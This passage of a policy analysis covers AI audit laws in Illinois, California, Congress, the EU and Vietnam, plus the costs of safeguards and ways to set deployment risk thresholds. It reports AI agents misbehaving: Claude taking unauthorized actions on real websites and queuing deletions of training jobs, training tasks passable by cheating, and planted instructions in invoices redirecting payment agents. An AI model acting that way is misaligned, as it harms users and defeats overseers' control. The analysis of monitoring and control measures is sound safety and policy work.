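| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Nobody |
| California, SB 813 | Signed 9 September 2026; criteria for auditors due by 1 January 2028 | Nobody |
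| California, AB 1405 | Enacted 9 September 2026; register of auditors due by 1 January 2029 | Nobody |
| US Congress, FRONTIER Act | Referred to House committees 23 July 2026 | Large frontier developers, if it passes |

### What Illinois requires

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

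From 2028, a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The framework must explain how the company decides that a model could be dangerous, what it does in response, and how it protects the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models. It must also cover models used only inside the company. The Hugging Face break-in began during this kind of internal use.

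The Act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. It covers only single incidents that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or committing a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight.

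Each year the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the company's internal controls. The text the Illinois General Assembly passed limits the audit to Section 10, which covers the framework, the reports on new models and the developer's public statements about risk. The duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it unless the developer also promises this in its framework. Two law firm publications, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and a client note by Cooley, instead describe the audit as covering compliance with the whole Act.

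A bigger weakness is that each developer writes most of its own rules. The Act lists the topics, but the developer chooses how dangerous a model must be to need extra safeguards, and what those safeguards are. If a company sets lax thresholds and keeps to them, an honest auditor will have to report that it complied. And because the state can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, the developer has a reason to promise little. Publication partly counteracts this, since anyone can compare the framework with those of rivals. A developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

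The auditor must be competent in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace a critical one the following year. Gujarat's experiment took both powers away from factories. Illinois will publish a list of registered large frontier developers, which will make a missing audit easier to notice than it is under New York City's hiring law.

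Auditors get access to all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. The developer can make them read these on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act doesn't mention access to the models themselves, so it's unclear whether an auditor could insist on testing one.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, to protect such things as trade secrets or cybersecurity. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full report. METR secured from Anthropic the right to disclose whether its conclusions depend on redacted material, but the Act gives auditors no such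 right.

Only the attorney general can sue, seeking up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The first fine might be no higher than the price of a moderate-level (AAL-2) audit. Customers and investors may be a stronger reason to comply than the fine.

### What a clean audit would mean for the invoice agent

If the developer of the invoice agent's model gets a clean Illinois audit in 2028, the accounts manager will know that the developer substantially followed its own plan for preventing catastrophes. The auditor won't have examined the agent's bank login, its spending caps or who can edit the supplier records, because the deployer controls those.

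The audit probably won't cover the model's resistance to text planted in invoices either, because ordinary invoice fraud is too small. Even with no safeguards, the agent would lose $3.65 million in a year, less than half of 1% of the Act's $1 billion threshold for a single incident. A fraud that worked on many companies at once might qualify. If one planted instruction made agents built on the same model send fraudsters $200,000 from each of 6,000 companies, the losses would total $1.2 billion. The developer ought to consider that possibility in its framework, but the auditor would still have no duty to inspect any of the companies.

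Even if the Act had been in force, it might not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in. A reportable incident has to involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI could have argued that the break-in involved none of these. An audit might have been more useful, because a developer's framework has to cover internal use. If OpenAI's framework had promised to monitor internal tests, an auditor could have found that the monitors weren't running.

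### California regulates the auditors

California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September, but neither requires a company to hire one. As enacted, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. It explicitly does not require anyone to use one to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. Under an earlier version, a commission would have written a minimum compliance standard and an advanced safety standard, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but the legislature dropped both standards.

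SB 813 gives companies a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive evidence. This applies to companies that use AI as well as those that develop it, so a company that uses an agent to handle invoices might eventually find an audit worth buying.

Under AB 1405, only registered auditors can sell or carry out audits of the AI controls a company needs to comply with state law from January 2029, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor can't audit a system it helped to build, or assign anyone who worked for the client in the past year on the matter under audit. Each report must describe what the auditor didn't assess and what evidence was missing, which would help the invoice company's insurer recognise a narrow audit. Accountants who follow their profession's standards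 are exempt from some of these rules.

Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, said California was taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*). Virginia has only ordered a study of verification organisations.

### The federal proposals

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a more demanding federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Obernolte's office, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license verification organisations, and large frontier developers would have to hire one. The auditor would check whether the developer followed its framework. It would also check whether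 the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which Illinois doesn't require auditors to consider.

Fines could reach $1 million a day. The center could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence or relied on obsolete methods. However, the draft would protect auditors from claims over losses caused by a model they had audited. This might attract more firms to a very small field, but it would also remove one reason for them to be careful.

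In July the sponsors turned this part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). It would require large frontier developers to undergo an annual independent compliance audit (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section*, 2026). According to a summary by the tracking service BillTrack50, only "very large" developers would need continuing assessments by licensed verification organisations. The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

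The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Europe and Vietnam

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, one tenth of Illinois's threshold. The developer must test such a model, including by attacking it, but can do the testing itself. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough or the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The European Commission can also evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so.

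The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring. Cooley explains that the makers of certain high-risk systems must check them against the Act's requirements, in what is called a conformity assessment, though many can do this themselves. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Vietnam's law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and after significant changes. This suits agents better than an annual audit of the developer, because it covers the system that will do the work and is repeated when that system changes. It is also more likely to delay deployment.

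### Who falls outside

Companies that only use AI are the largest group the American laws don't cover. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that many organisations may be overestimating how much the federal draft would affect them.

Illinois also exempts developers with revenue of $500 million or less from the framework and the audit, although those that train frontier models must still report serious incidents. A start-up could raise billions from investors and train a very powerful model without needing an audit until its revenue passed $500 million. The FRONTIER Act would partly fix this by taking development spending into account as well as revenue.

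The computing threshold may leave a larger gap. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A developer that has trained even one model above the threshold can be required to have an audit, but its framework has to cover only the models above the threshold. Some of the world's most capable models could therefore fall outside the Illinois audit. The Act counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so whether a particular model is covered might depend on how the developer calculated that total. The EU's lower threshold would cover more of these models, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its computing threshold.

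The Illinois Act also covers foreign developers. DLA Piper notes that the Act sets no minimum level of activity in the state. But Illinois would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are even harder to cover. The Illinois Act counts publishing the weights as deployment, so a large developer that does this must undergo the same audit as any other. But the audit doesn't extend to downloaded copies. Someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards and run it on a private computer, and the developer can't monitor or stop them.

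This matters more as the gap between open and closed models narrows. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability. Both lags are shorter than the year between Illinois audits, so a dangerous ability could spread from a closed model to open ones before an auditor had reported on the closed model.

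Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using AI agents (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026). Some attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models, and others bought illicitly resold access to models. An audit law can do little about open models, so the invoice company has to rely on its own permissions and guardrails to stop bills written by them.

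### The arguments over audit laws

In June 2026, before he called for a slowdown, Amodei proposed compulsory testing of frontier models and government power to block a release. The Illinois Act gives the government no such power. A developer can publish its report on a new model the day it releases the model, and the annual audit may come months later. The audits also start after the period covered by Amodei's forecast of an internet takeover.

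AI companies don't consistently support or oppose audits. Pachocki's support for enforceable standards, for example, seems inconsistent with the lobbying that Bores attributes to OpenAI. But a company can sincerely support audits in general and still fight over who chooses the auditor or how much the public gets to see, and those details largely determine how useful the audit is.

One objection is that audits entrench large companies, which can afford them more easily than smaller rivals can. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replied in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" developing the most powerful models, not start-ups. The cost estimates support him. Brundage and colleagues' most basic audit costs at most $600,000, or 0.12% of revenue for a developer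 that has just reached $500 million. But customers may come to expect audits even from developers that the law exempts. For a start-up with revenue of $5 million, even a $300,000 audit would cost 6% of revenue.

The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, and Levi and colleagues warn of a growing patchwork of such laws. State audit requirements don't yet conflict much, because only Illinois has one. The Illinois, California and New York laws are otherwise so similar that DLA Piper sees a national standard emerging. Some details differ. For example, developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident in Illinois and New York and 15 days in California, but a company can satisfy all three laws by meeting the shortest deadline. Illinois will also let developers comply by following a federal law instead, if that law is at least as strict and includes independent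 audits. Conflicts could become more serious if several states required audits with different criteria. To limit such conflicts, SB 813 directs California's agency to accept similar audits done for other purposes where practicable.

Congress could override the states. The June draft would suspend state laws on model development for three years, a provision that had already brought Trahan significant pushback, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A House Democratic commission on AI also criticised the draft as inadequate. A federal audit that tested whether a developer's framework was good enough would improve on the Illinois audit, but states could not step in if the federal regulator proved weak. Under the draft, states could still regulate how companies use AI, so a state could require an audit of the invoice agent.

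## What the safeguards cost in speed

If a state required an audit of the invoice agent, the company would have to pay for it and might have to wait. The calibration argument's fourth premise is that such expenses and delays are small. That seems true of most automatic checks on ordinary agents, but much less true of checks at the laboratories that train the most capable models.

### Five kinds of delay

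A safeguard can slow each action, prevent an agent from finishing some tasks, delay a product's launch, discourage companies from adopting agents, or hold up the development of new models. How much each of these matters depends on the job. A two-second check would go unnoticed by a supplier who expects payment within 30 days, but it would spoil an agent's phone conversation with a customer.

The same safeguard often slows one thing and speeds up another.

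| Safeguard | What it slows | What it can speed up |
|---|---|---|
| AI reviewer in place of a person | Each checked action, slightly | Whole tasks, because the agent doesn't wait for someone to click "yes" |
| Sandbox | Setting up the agent and adding tools later | Work inside the sandbox, which needs no approval |
| Audit before launch | The launch | Adoption, if customers or insurers were waiting for the result |
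| Monitoring of models in training | Development of new models | The response to an incident, because staff hear of it sooner |

Someone who measures only one of these effects can make almost any safeguard look free or ruinous.

### Checks, retries and audits

Automatic checks usually add little delay or expense to each action. In Claude Code's auto mode, more than nine in ten harmless actions need only a one-word answer from the classifier's quick first stage. Anthropic says the slower second stage reuses most of the first stage's computation. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns users that the checks may have a small effect on cost and delay. In August, the company stopped charging users on several plans for the classifier, though it still pays for the computing.

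False blocks can cost more because they interrupt the work. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, the chance that a job with 100 checked actions meets at least one is

1 − 0.996^100 ≈ 33%.

A third of such jobs would fail if a false block ended the job, but the model can try something else, so a false block usually leads to only one retry. Retries help less when the check is often wrong. In the stress test with deliberately vague requests, auto mode blocked 32% of the harmless actions it checked. At that rate, if blocks were independent, nearly one in five jobs with ten checked actions would be blocked three times in a row, at which point the program stops and asks a person.

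Users' experience so far seems closer to the lower rate. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll software company Gusto included a block. Anthropic treats this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks, but the figure can't show how many of the blocks were correct.

Some safeguards prevent agents from completing some tasks. CaMeL completed 77% of its test tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Human approval is the slowest check, taking from a few seconds to a week per decision.

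Waiting for an audit can cost a company more than the audit's fee. The most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose costs at most $600,000 but can take a few months. Suppose a software firm expects a new agent to bring in $1 million a month and delays the launch for a three-month audit. It receives $3 million later than planned, and never recovers much of that if a newer product soon replaces the agent. Auditors can shorten the wait by starting while the agent is still in development. A yearly audit like the one in Illinois doesn't have to delay a launch, but customers may be exposed to a fault for months before auditors find it. Inspections of existing operations can also cost companies little. In California, workplace inspections did no detectable damage to business.

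### Slower work on new models

The clearest slowdowns are at the frontier laboratories. When OpenAI first disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it said it was imposing strict controls on its infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave details four weeks later. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was on hold. It had also stopped research jobs in which models could run code or use tools with internet access. It was letting these jobs resume one at a time as they met new security standards, but many had not yet restarted.

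OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which are more thorough but use more computing. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it monitors, though the figure varies widely between jobs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also gives 20%, as the average added load on parts of training. At that rate, a job that took ten days without monitoring would take about twelve if the laboratory had no spare computers.

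The increase in OpenAI's total computing is probably smaller than 20%. OpenAI has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out. If that share were a quarter, the total would rise by 5%. The Next Web adds that customers won't pay for the monitoring, because the 20% figure covers internal research.

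Not having the monitoring was expensive too. Experts told Fortune that OpenAI probably spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate the break-in. Some or all of that may have come out of its existing research budget, according to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), in which case the investigation also displaced research. Fortune quotes Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, as saying that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security".

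Anthropic slowed some of its work as well. In April it stopped all changes to the simulated tasks on which it trains models, and rebuilt the system behind them over about a month. Its staff had been producing new tasks faster than anyone could check them. During the freeze they found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including broken tasks and ones a model could pass by cheating. In a separate effort that began the same month, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. After the summer's incidents it also paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks.

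Some of these delays came from adding safeguards late. Checking each training task as someone writes it takes time every day, but it avoids a month-long freeze on changes. Much of the work of moving research jobs to safer computers has to be done only once, though a permanent monitoring system is a continuing burden. The burden in the summer of 2026 may therefore have been heavier than it would be for a laboratory that has safeguards from the start. It could also grow, since more capable models may need stronger isolation and more expensive monitors.

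In October, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations after Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) said the cutoff would last until the company could guarantee control of its agents. The cutoff prevents tests from sending another false tip to the police. But testers now have to use imitations of websites, which may behave differently from real ones. The restriction could therefore slow safety research as well as product development.

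### Safeguards that speed up work

An agent with firm limits needs less supervision. In October 2025, Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported that sandboxing had cut permission requests by 84% in the company's own use of Claude Code. However, somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new tool.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users at business customers that adopted auto mode completed about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). But these users chose auto mode, and the first to choose it may have been keen programmers who already gave Claude more work. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software. Still, removing dozens of interruptions a day probably has some effect on output.

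Auto mode may also have reduced harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Again, users had chosen the mode themselves, perhaps for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the difference.

A single correct block can save more time than thousands of checks take. In one long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of AI chips. A classifier stopped it, so the researchers who owned those jobs didn't have to restart them.

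Safeguards may also encourage companies to adopt agents. In a panel discussion reported in *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025), Kathleen Peters of the credit-reporting company Experian said adoption was slowing because companies don't fully understand what happens when an agent oversteps its guardrails, or what they could fall back on. Dev Rishi, a manager at the security company Rubrik, called security and governance the main obstacle. He had spent four months meeting executives from 180 companies. About half were still experimenting with agents, a quarter were turning prototypes into working systems, 13% were expanding their use and 12% hadn't started.

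Rubrik sells security, so its customers may worry about security more than most companies do, and Rishi gains if others share that worry. The meetings took place in 2025, when agents were much less capable. Companies also hesitate for reasons other than security. Rakesh Jain of the hospital group Mass General Brigham told the same panel that his organisation was waiting to see which agents its existing software suppliers would build, a wait that better guardrails would not have ended.

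### Vendor statistics and outside approval

Some vendors credit governance, meaning controls such as access rules and records of which systems use which data, with getting more AI into use. Databricks, a software company that sells governance tools, reported in *State of AI Agents* (2026) that companies using such tools put more than 12 times as many AI projects into production as those that didn't.

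A difference that large could appear even if the tools had no effect. Suppose ten large companies each have 60 AI projects in production and ninety small ones each have five. If only the large companies buy governance tools, because their lawyers insist, the average company with the tools has 12 times as many projects as the average company without them. Cause and effect might also run the other way, since a company has little reason to buy controls for live systems until it is about to launch some.

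To find out whether governance helps, a large company could give governance tools to a randomly chosen half of its departments, then compare the share of trial projects that each half put into use. It would also need to count the harm those projects did afterwards, because tools that only made managers feel safer would increase adoption without reducing harm.

Research on ordinary software gives a reason to doubt the value of requiring outside approval. *Accelerate* (2018), a book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim based on four years of industry surveys, found that teams that needed approval from an outside body, such as a senior manager or a change committee, released software less often and took longer to do it. Their releases failed about as often as other teams' did. Teams that reviewed each other's changes, or had no approval process, did better. The book recommends peer review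 combined with automated tests that reject bad changes.

This is also a correlation. A company whose software has often failed may introduce a committee for that reason, and its failure rate might be higher without one. The failures in the survey were mostly ones that a team would notice, such as an outage, so they provide little evidence about a hidden weakness that a fraudster exploits a year later, or about a catastrophe too rare to appear in a survey.

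But the finding is a good reason not to make an auditor approve every change to an agent. The invoice company might reword its agent's instructions twice a week. If each change had to wait ten days for an outside committee, staff would save up changes and submit them in large batches, which are harder to check. The inspections that reduced injuries in California and the audits that reduced pollution in Gujarat examined how a workplace or factory was operating, without requiring approval of each change. An auditor could likewise set the invoice agent's tests, leave software to run them after every change, and return only if one failed or the company wanted to give the agent new powers.

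### The invoice agent's daily balance

Each day, the invoice agent's guardrail holds about 40 harmless actions and about 4 harmful ones, and a reviewer spends nearly an hour and a half checking them. If the reviewer refuses every harmful action held, the guardrail and the $500 cap together reduce the average daily loss from $10,000 to at most $425.

The hour and a half leaves out the approvals that the cap requires. Assume the agent makes 80 payments a day above $500, each takes two minutes to approve, and staff time costs $40 an hour. Assume also that the model costs $300 a day to run and the checks add 20%. The 20% comes from OpenAI's research monitoring and is probably too high for an accounts department.

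| | Dollars a day |
|---|---|
| Losses prevented | 9,575 |
| Review of 44 held actions (88 minutes) | −59 |
| Approval of 80 payments above $500 (160 minutes) | −107 |
| Computing for the checks | −60 |
| Net saving | about 9,350 |

The company could also spend $100,000 a year ($274 a day) on engineers to maintain the rules, with little effect on the result. Even if reviewers were as careless as the volunteers who approved 55% of harmful requests, the guardrail alone would save $3,700 a day. On these numbers the safeguards don't work against deployment, because most companies would switch off an agent that loses $10,000 a day.

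If errors are cheap, a guardrail with human review can cost more than it saves. Suppose a similar agent sorts incoming mail, and each harmful action costs $20 because someone has to find a misplaced letter. Without safeguards, the company loses $100 a day. The guardrail would prevent $83 of that, but running it and reviewing the actions it holds would cost $119. The company would do better to skip the review and let the agent retry whatever the guardrail blocks, or to accept the errors.

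The balance also changes if false blocks are expensive. An agent that orders urgent spare parts for factories might have the same error rates as the invoice agent, but each wrongly held order could idle a production line at a cost of $500. Forty of these a day would cost $20,000, twice the losses from having no guardrail. If the company could cut the false-block rate to 0.04%, the daily cost would fall to about $2,000. Otherwise, it could let the orders go through and have a person check them within the hour, while it can still cancel them.

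All these calculations include only the company's own money. A harmful action that costs the company $20 may cost a customer far more, so a safeguard that costs the company more than it saves could still be worth having.

### When only one company waits

The cost of a delay also depends on whether rivals have to wait. Suppose two firms are about to launch competing invoice agents, and each expects revenue of $1 million a month. If both must wait two months for an audit, each receives $2 million late, and neither gains on the other. If only one waits, the other can sign up customers who will then stay for years because changing accounting software is a nuisance. If the careful firm loses a fifth of its expected customers for three years, the delay costs it a further

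0.2 × $1 million × 36 months = $7.2 million.

The same audit costs the firm more than four times as much when its rival can skip it. This is the best economic argument for making an audit compulsory. A firm might sensibly refuse to delay deployment for an audit on its own, yet sincerely support a law that requires every firm to do so.

OpenAI announced its pause in August, days after Anthropic had published a 186-page risk report and argued that its own safeguards made a slowdown unnecessary. But at the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that both companies were delaying some releases but that neither was stopping. Anthropic said in its disclosure that a company can by itself put safety ahead of speed when they conflict, but that action by the whole field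 requires verifiable coordination between governments and industry.

The company that uses the invoice agent faces less competitive pressure to skip the guardrail, because a rival that skipped it would bear most of the resulting losses itself. The incentive to add safeguards is weakest where the damage would fall on strangers, as it did at Hugging Face. In such cases the developer bears the full burden of its safeguards, while much of the benefit goes to people who will never know they were at risk.

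Even a shared delay can put developers at a disadvantage if it doesn't cover all their competitors. An American law might require every large domestic developer to undergo a three-month audit before release. Raschka calculated that the best closed models led China's best open-weight model by the same three months, so the delay could use up that lead if developers outside the law kept working at full speed. A shorter audit, or one that runs during development, would give American developers less reason to oppose the law.

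## Deciding when an agent is safe enough to deploy

A safeguard can be worth adding even if it leaves more risk than anyone should accept. To decide whether an agent is safe enough, a company or regulator needs a risk threshold above which the agent doesn't run. People who argue about AI agents often leave this threshold unstated, so two of them can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about deploying it.

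### Four ways to set a threshold

The most familiar method compares expected loss with benefit. Suppose the invoice agent saves its company $1,500 a day in wages, after the cost of its checks. With the guardrail alone, it loses an average of $1,700 a day, so the company shouldn't use it. The $500 cap reduces that average to at most $425, which makes the agent worth using. But a low average doesn't rule out a rare loss large enough to bankrupt the company, and this calculation leaves out losses to other people.

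A company could instead ask whether the agent does less harm than the people it replaces. If clerks would make two harmful payments in 10,000 actions, an agent that makes 0.85 is safer. This seems fair, since nobody expects clerks to be perfect. However, an agent can repeat one mistake on every bill it handles overnight, whereas different clerks make different mistakes. A cheap agent will probably also be given more bills to handle. If it does half as much harm per bill as a clerk but handles ten times as many, the total harm rises fivefold.

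A company can set a limit on an agent's worst-case loss without estimating how likely that loss is. It picks the largest loss it could absorb, say $50,000, and refuses to run any agent that could lose more before a person or an independent system steps in. An auditor can check an invoice agent's payment caps against that figure in an afternoon. Nobody can say what the largest loss would be for a coding agent with a command line and open internet access, so that agent doesn't qualify.

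Finally, a company can rely on the judgement of an insurer, which has to pay if it is wrong. It makes sense for an ordinary business to apply the worst-case limit before looking at averages, because a single large loss can bankrupt it even if the agent performs well on average.

### Sorting an agent's actions into tiers

A single safety threshold for a whole agent is often too crude, because the same agent may do both trivial and dangerous things. In January 2026 Singapore launched a framework that helps companies distinguish between the two. The government's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), presents it as the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses that deploy agents. The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New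 Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

The revised *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, separates what makes a failure severe from what makes one likely. Severity depends on how much error the job tolerates, what data and systems the agent can reach, and whether anyone can reverse its actions. For example, an agent can move a meeting it booked on the wrong day, but it can't take back an email it sent to a customer. Failure becomes more likely as the task gets more complex, the agent chooses more of its own steps, and it reads more outside material.

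In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a business automation firm, turned such factors into tiers before replacing its own IT help-desk software with an agent. It scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review every step. The last depends partly on scale, since nobody can review thousands of actions an hour. The final column of the table applies the same tests to the invoice agent.

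| Tier | Dayos's requests | What Dayos's agent may do | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, reversible | Password resets, access requests, status questions (60%) | Act without an engineer, with biweekly audits of a sample | Match a bill to a purchase order |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | Accounting codes, faulty connections between systems (30%) | Find the cause and propose a fix for an engineer to approve | Pay a known supplier more than $500 |
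| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | Live software releases, changes to security and permissions (10%) | Nothing | Change a supplier's bank details |

The bottom tier seems to allow too much. Dayos considers every action in it reversible, and it can certainly cancel a password reset. But an impostor who requests the reset may copy confidential files within minutes, and an audit days later can't retrieve them. A company should therefore judge whether an action is reversible by the worst use someone could make of it.

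How strict the tiers are also depends on who sets them. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes another Singaporean scheme, the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework. It scores each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, and a company must add safeguards only for risks that reach its chosen minimum on both. In one worked example, an agent that researches topics on the web has 38 possible risks, but only 10 reach the company's minimums of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. In the other, an agent that builds web apps has 48 possible risks, and 25 reach the minimums, partly because a more cautious company set the likelihood minimum at 3.

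Taken literally, this rule excludes the risks that worry advocates of pacing most. A catastrophe with an impact of 5 and a likelihood of 2 would fall below both companies' minimums, so neither would have to address it. A company could fix this by requiring safeguards against every risk with an impact of 5, however unlikely it seems. Khoo and colleagues do tell companies to assess the residual risk and add measures if it is unacceptable, but they let each company decide what is acceptable.

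### How many clean trials it takes

Once a company has chosen a maximum failure rate, it has to show that the agent stays below it. By the earlier formula for repeated attempts, an agent with a failure rate of *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of completing *n* independent trials without a failure. The highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with such a clean record is the one that makes this chance 5%:

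(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and it gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. The table shows what the rule requires of an agent that takes 10,000 actions a day.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at 10,000 actions a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 43 minutes |
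| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 300 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 30 billion | about 8,200 years |

A single failure during testing raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate of one in a million from about 3 million to about 4.7 million. Someone also has to check that each trial counted as a success had no failure. At 20 seconds each, checking 3 million trials would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

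Testing can work well for harms that are frequent and limited. A few weeks of careful checking would show fairly accurately how often an agent that pays invoices gets the amount wrong, and the company using it can afford those mistakes. The company can start the agent on small bills and extend its permissions as its track record grows.

Companies can't safely test for rare catastrophes by running the agent in real use, because a failed trial would be the disaster itself. The last row of the table is the rate at which a $1 billion disaster would cost an average of $1,000 a day. Ten thousand companies running the same agent would need 300 days to collect enough trials to test for that rate.

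Adaptive attackers are another problem, because the rule works only if future cases resemble the tested ones. A clean record against last year's fraudulent bills puts no limit on how often a new trick would succeed. The count also has to restart after any significant change to the system, and few developers leave a model unchanged for 300 days. METR found that Anthropic's models posed little risk mainly because their abilities were limited, so that finding can't be extended to more capable models.

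Testing safeguards separately takes far fewer trials than testing them together, but it can understate how often they all fail at once. If three safeguards each stop 300 attacks out of 300, each probably misses fewer than 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, multiplying these rates gives a joint failure rate below one in a million, after 900 trials instead of 3 million. But if even a tenth of the misses have a common cause, all three could fail together about once in 1,000 attacks, a thousand times as often.

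### Waymo's 270 million miles

Waymo's driverless taxis have a much better safety record to examine than any office agent. Waymo found that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that caused injury than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

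The evidence is strong because even good drivers crash often enough for their crash rates to be compared. Waymo estimated that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That implies about 185 crashes for Waymo and about 1,026 for human drivers. Chance could easily have moved Waymo's count by 27 in either direction, but the reduction would still have been between 79% and 85%.

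Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside confirmation is valuable. An independent study covering about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer for Waymo (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). The two analyses may count different kinds of crash, but both show a large improvement.

Deaths are harder to assess. Even if nobody had died in 270 million miles, the rule of three would show only that the death rate was below one per 90 million miles, which is roughly the rate on American roads.

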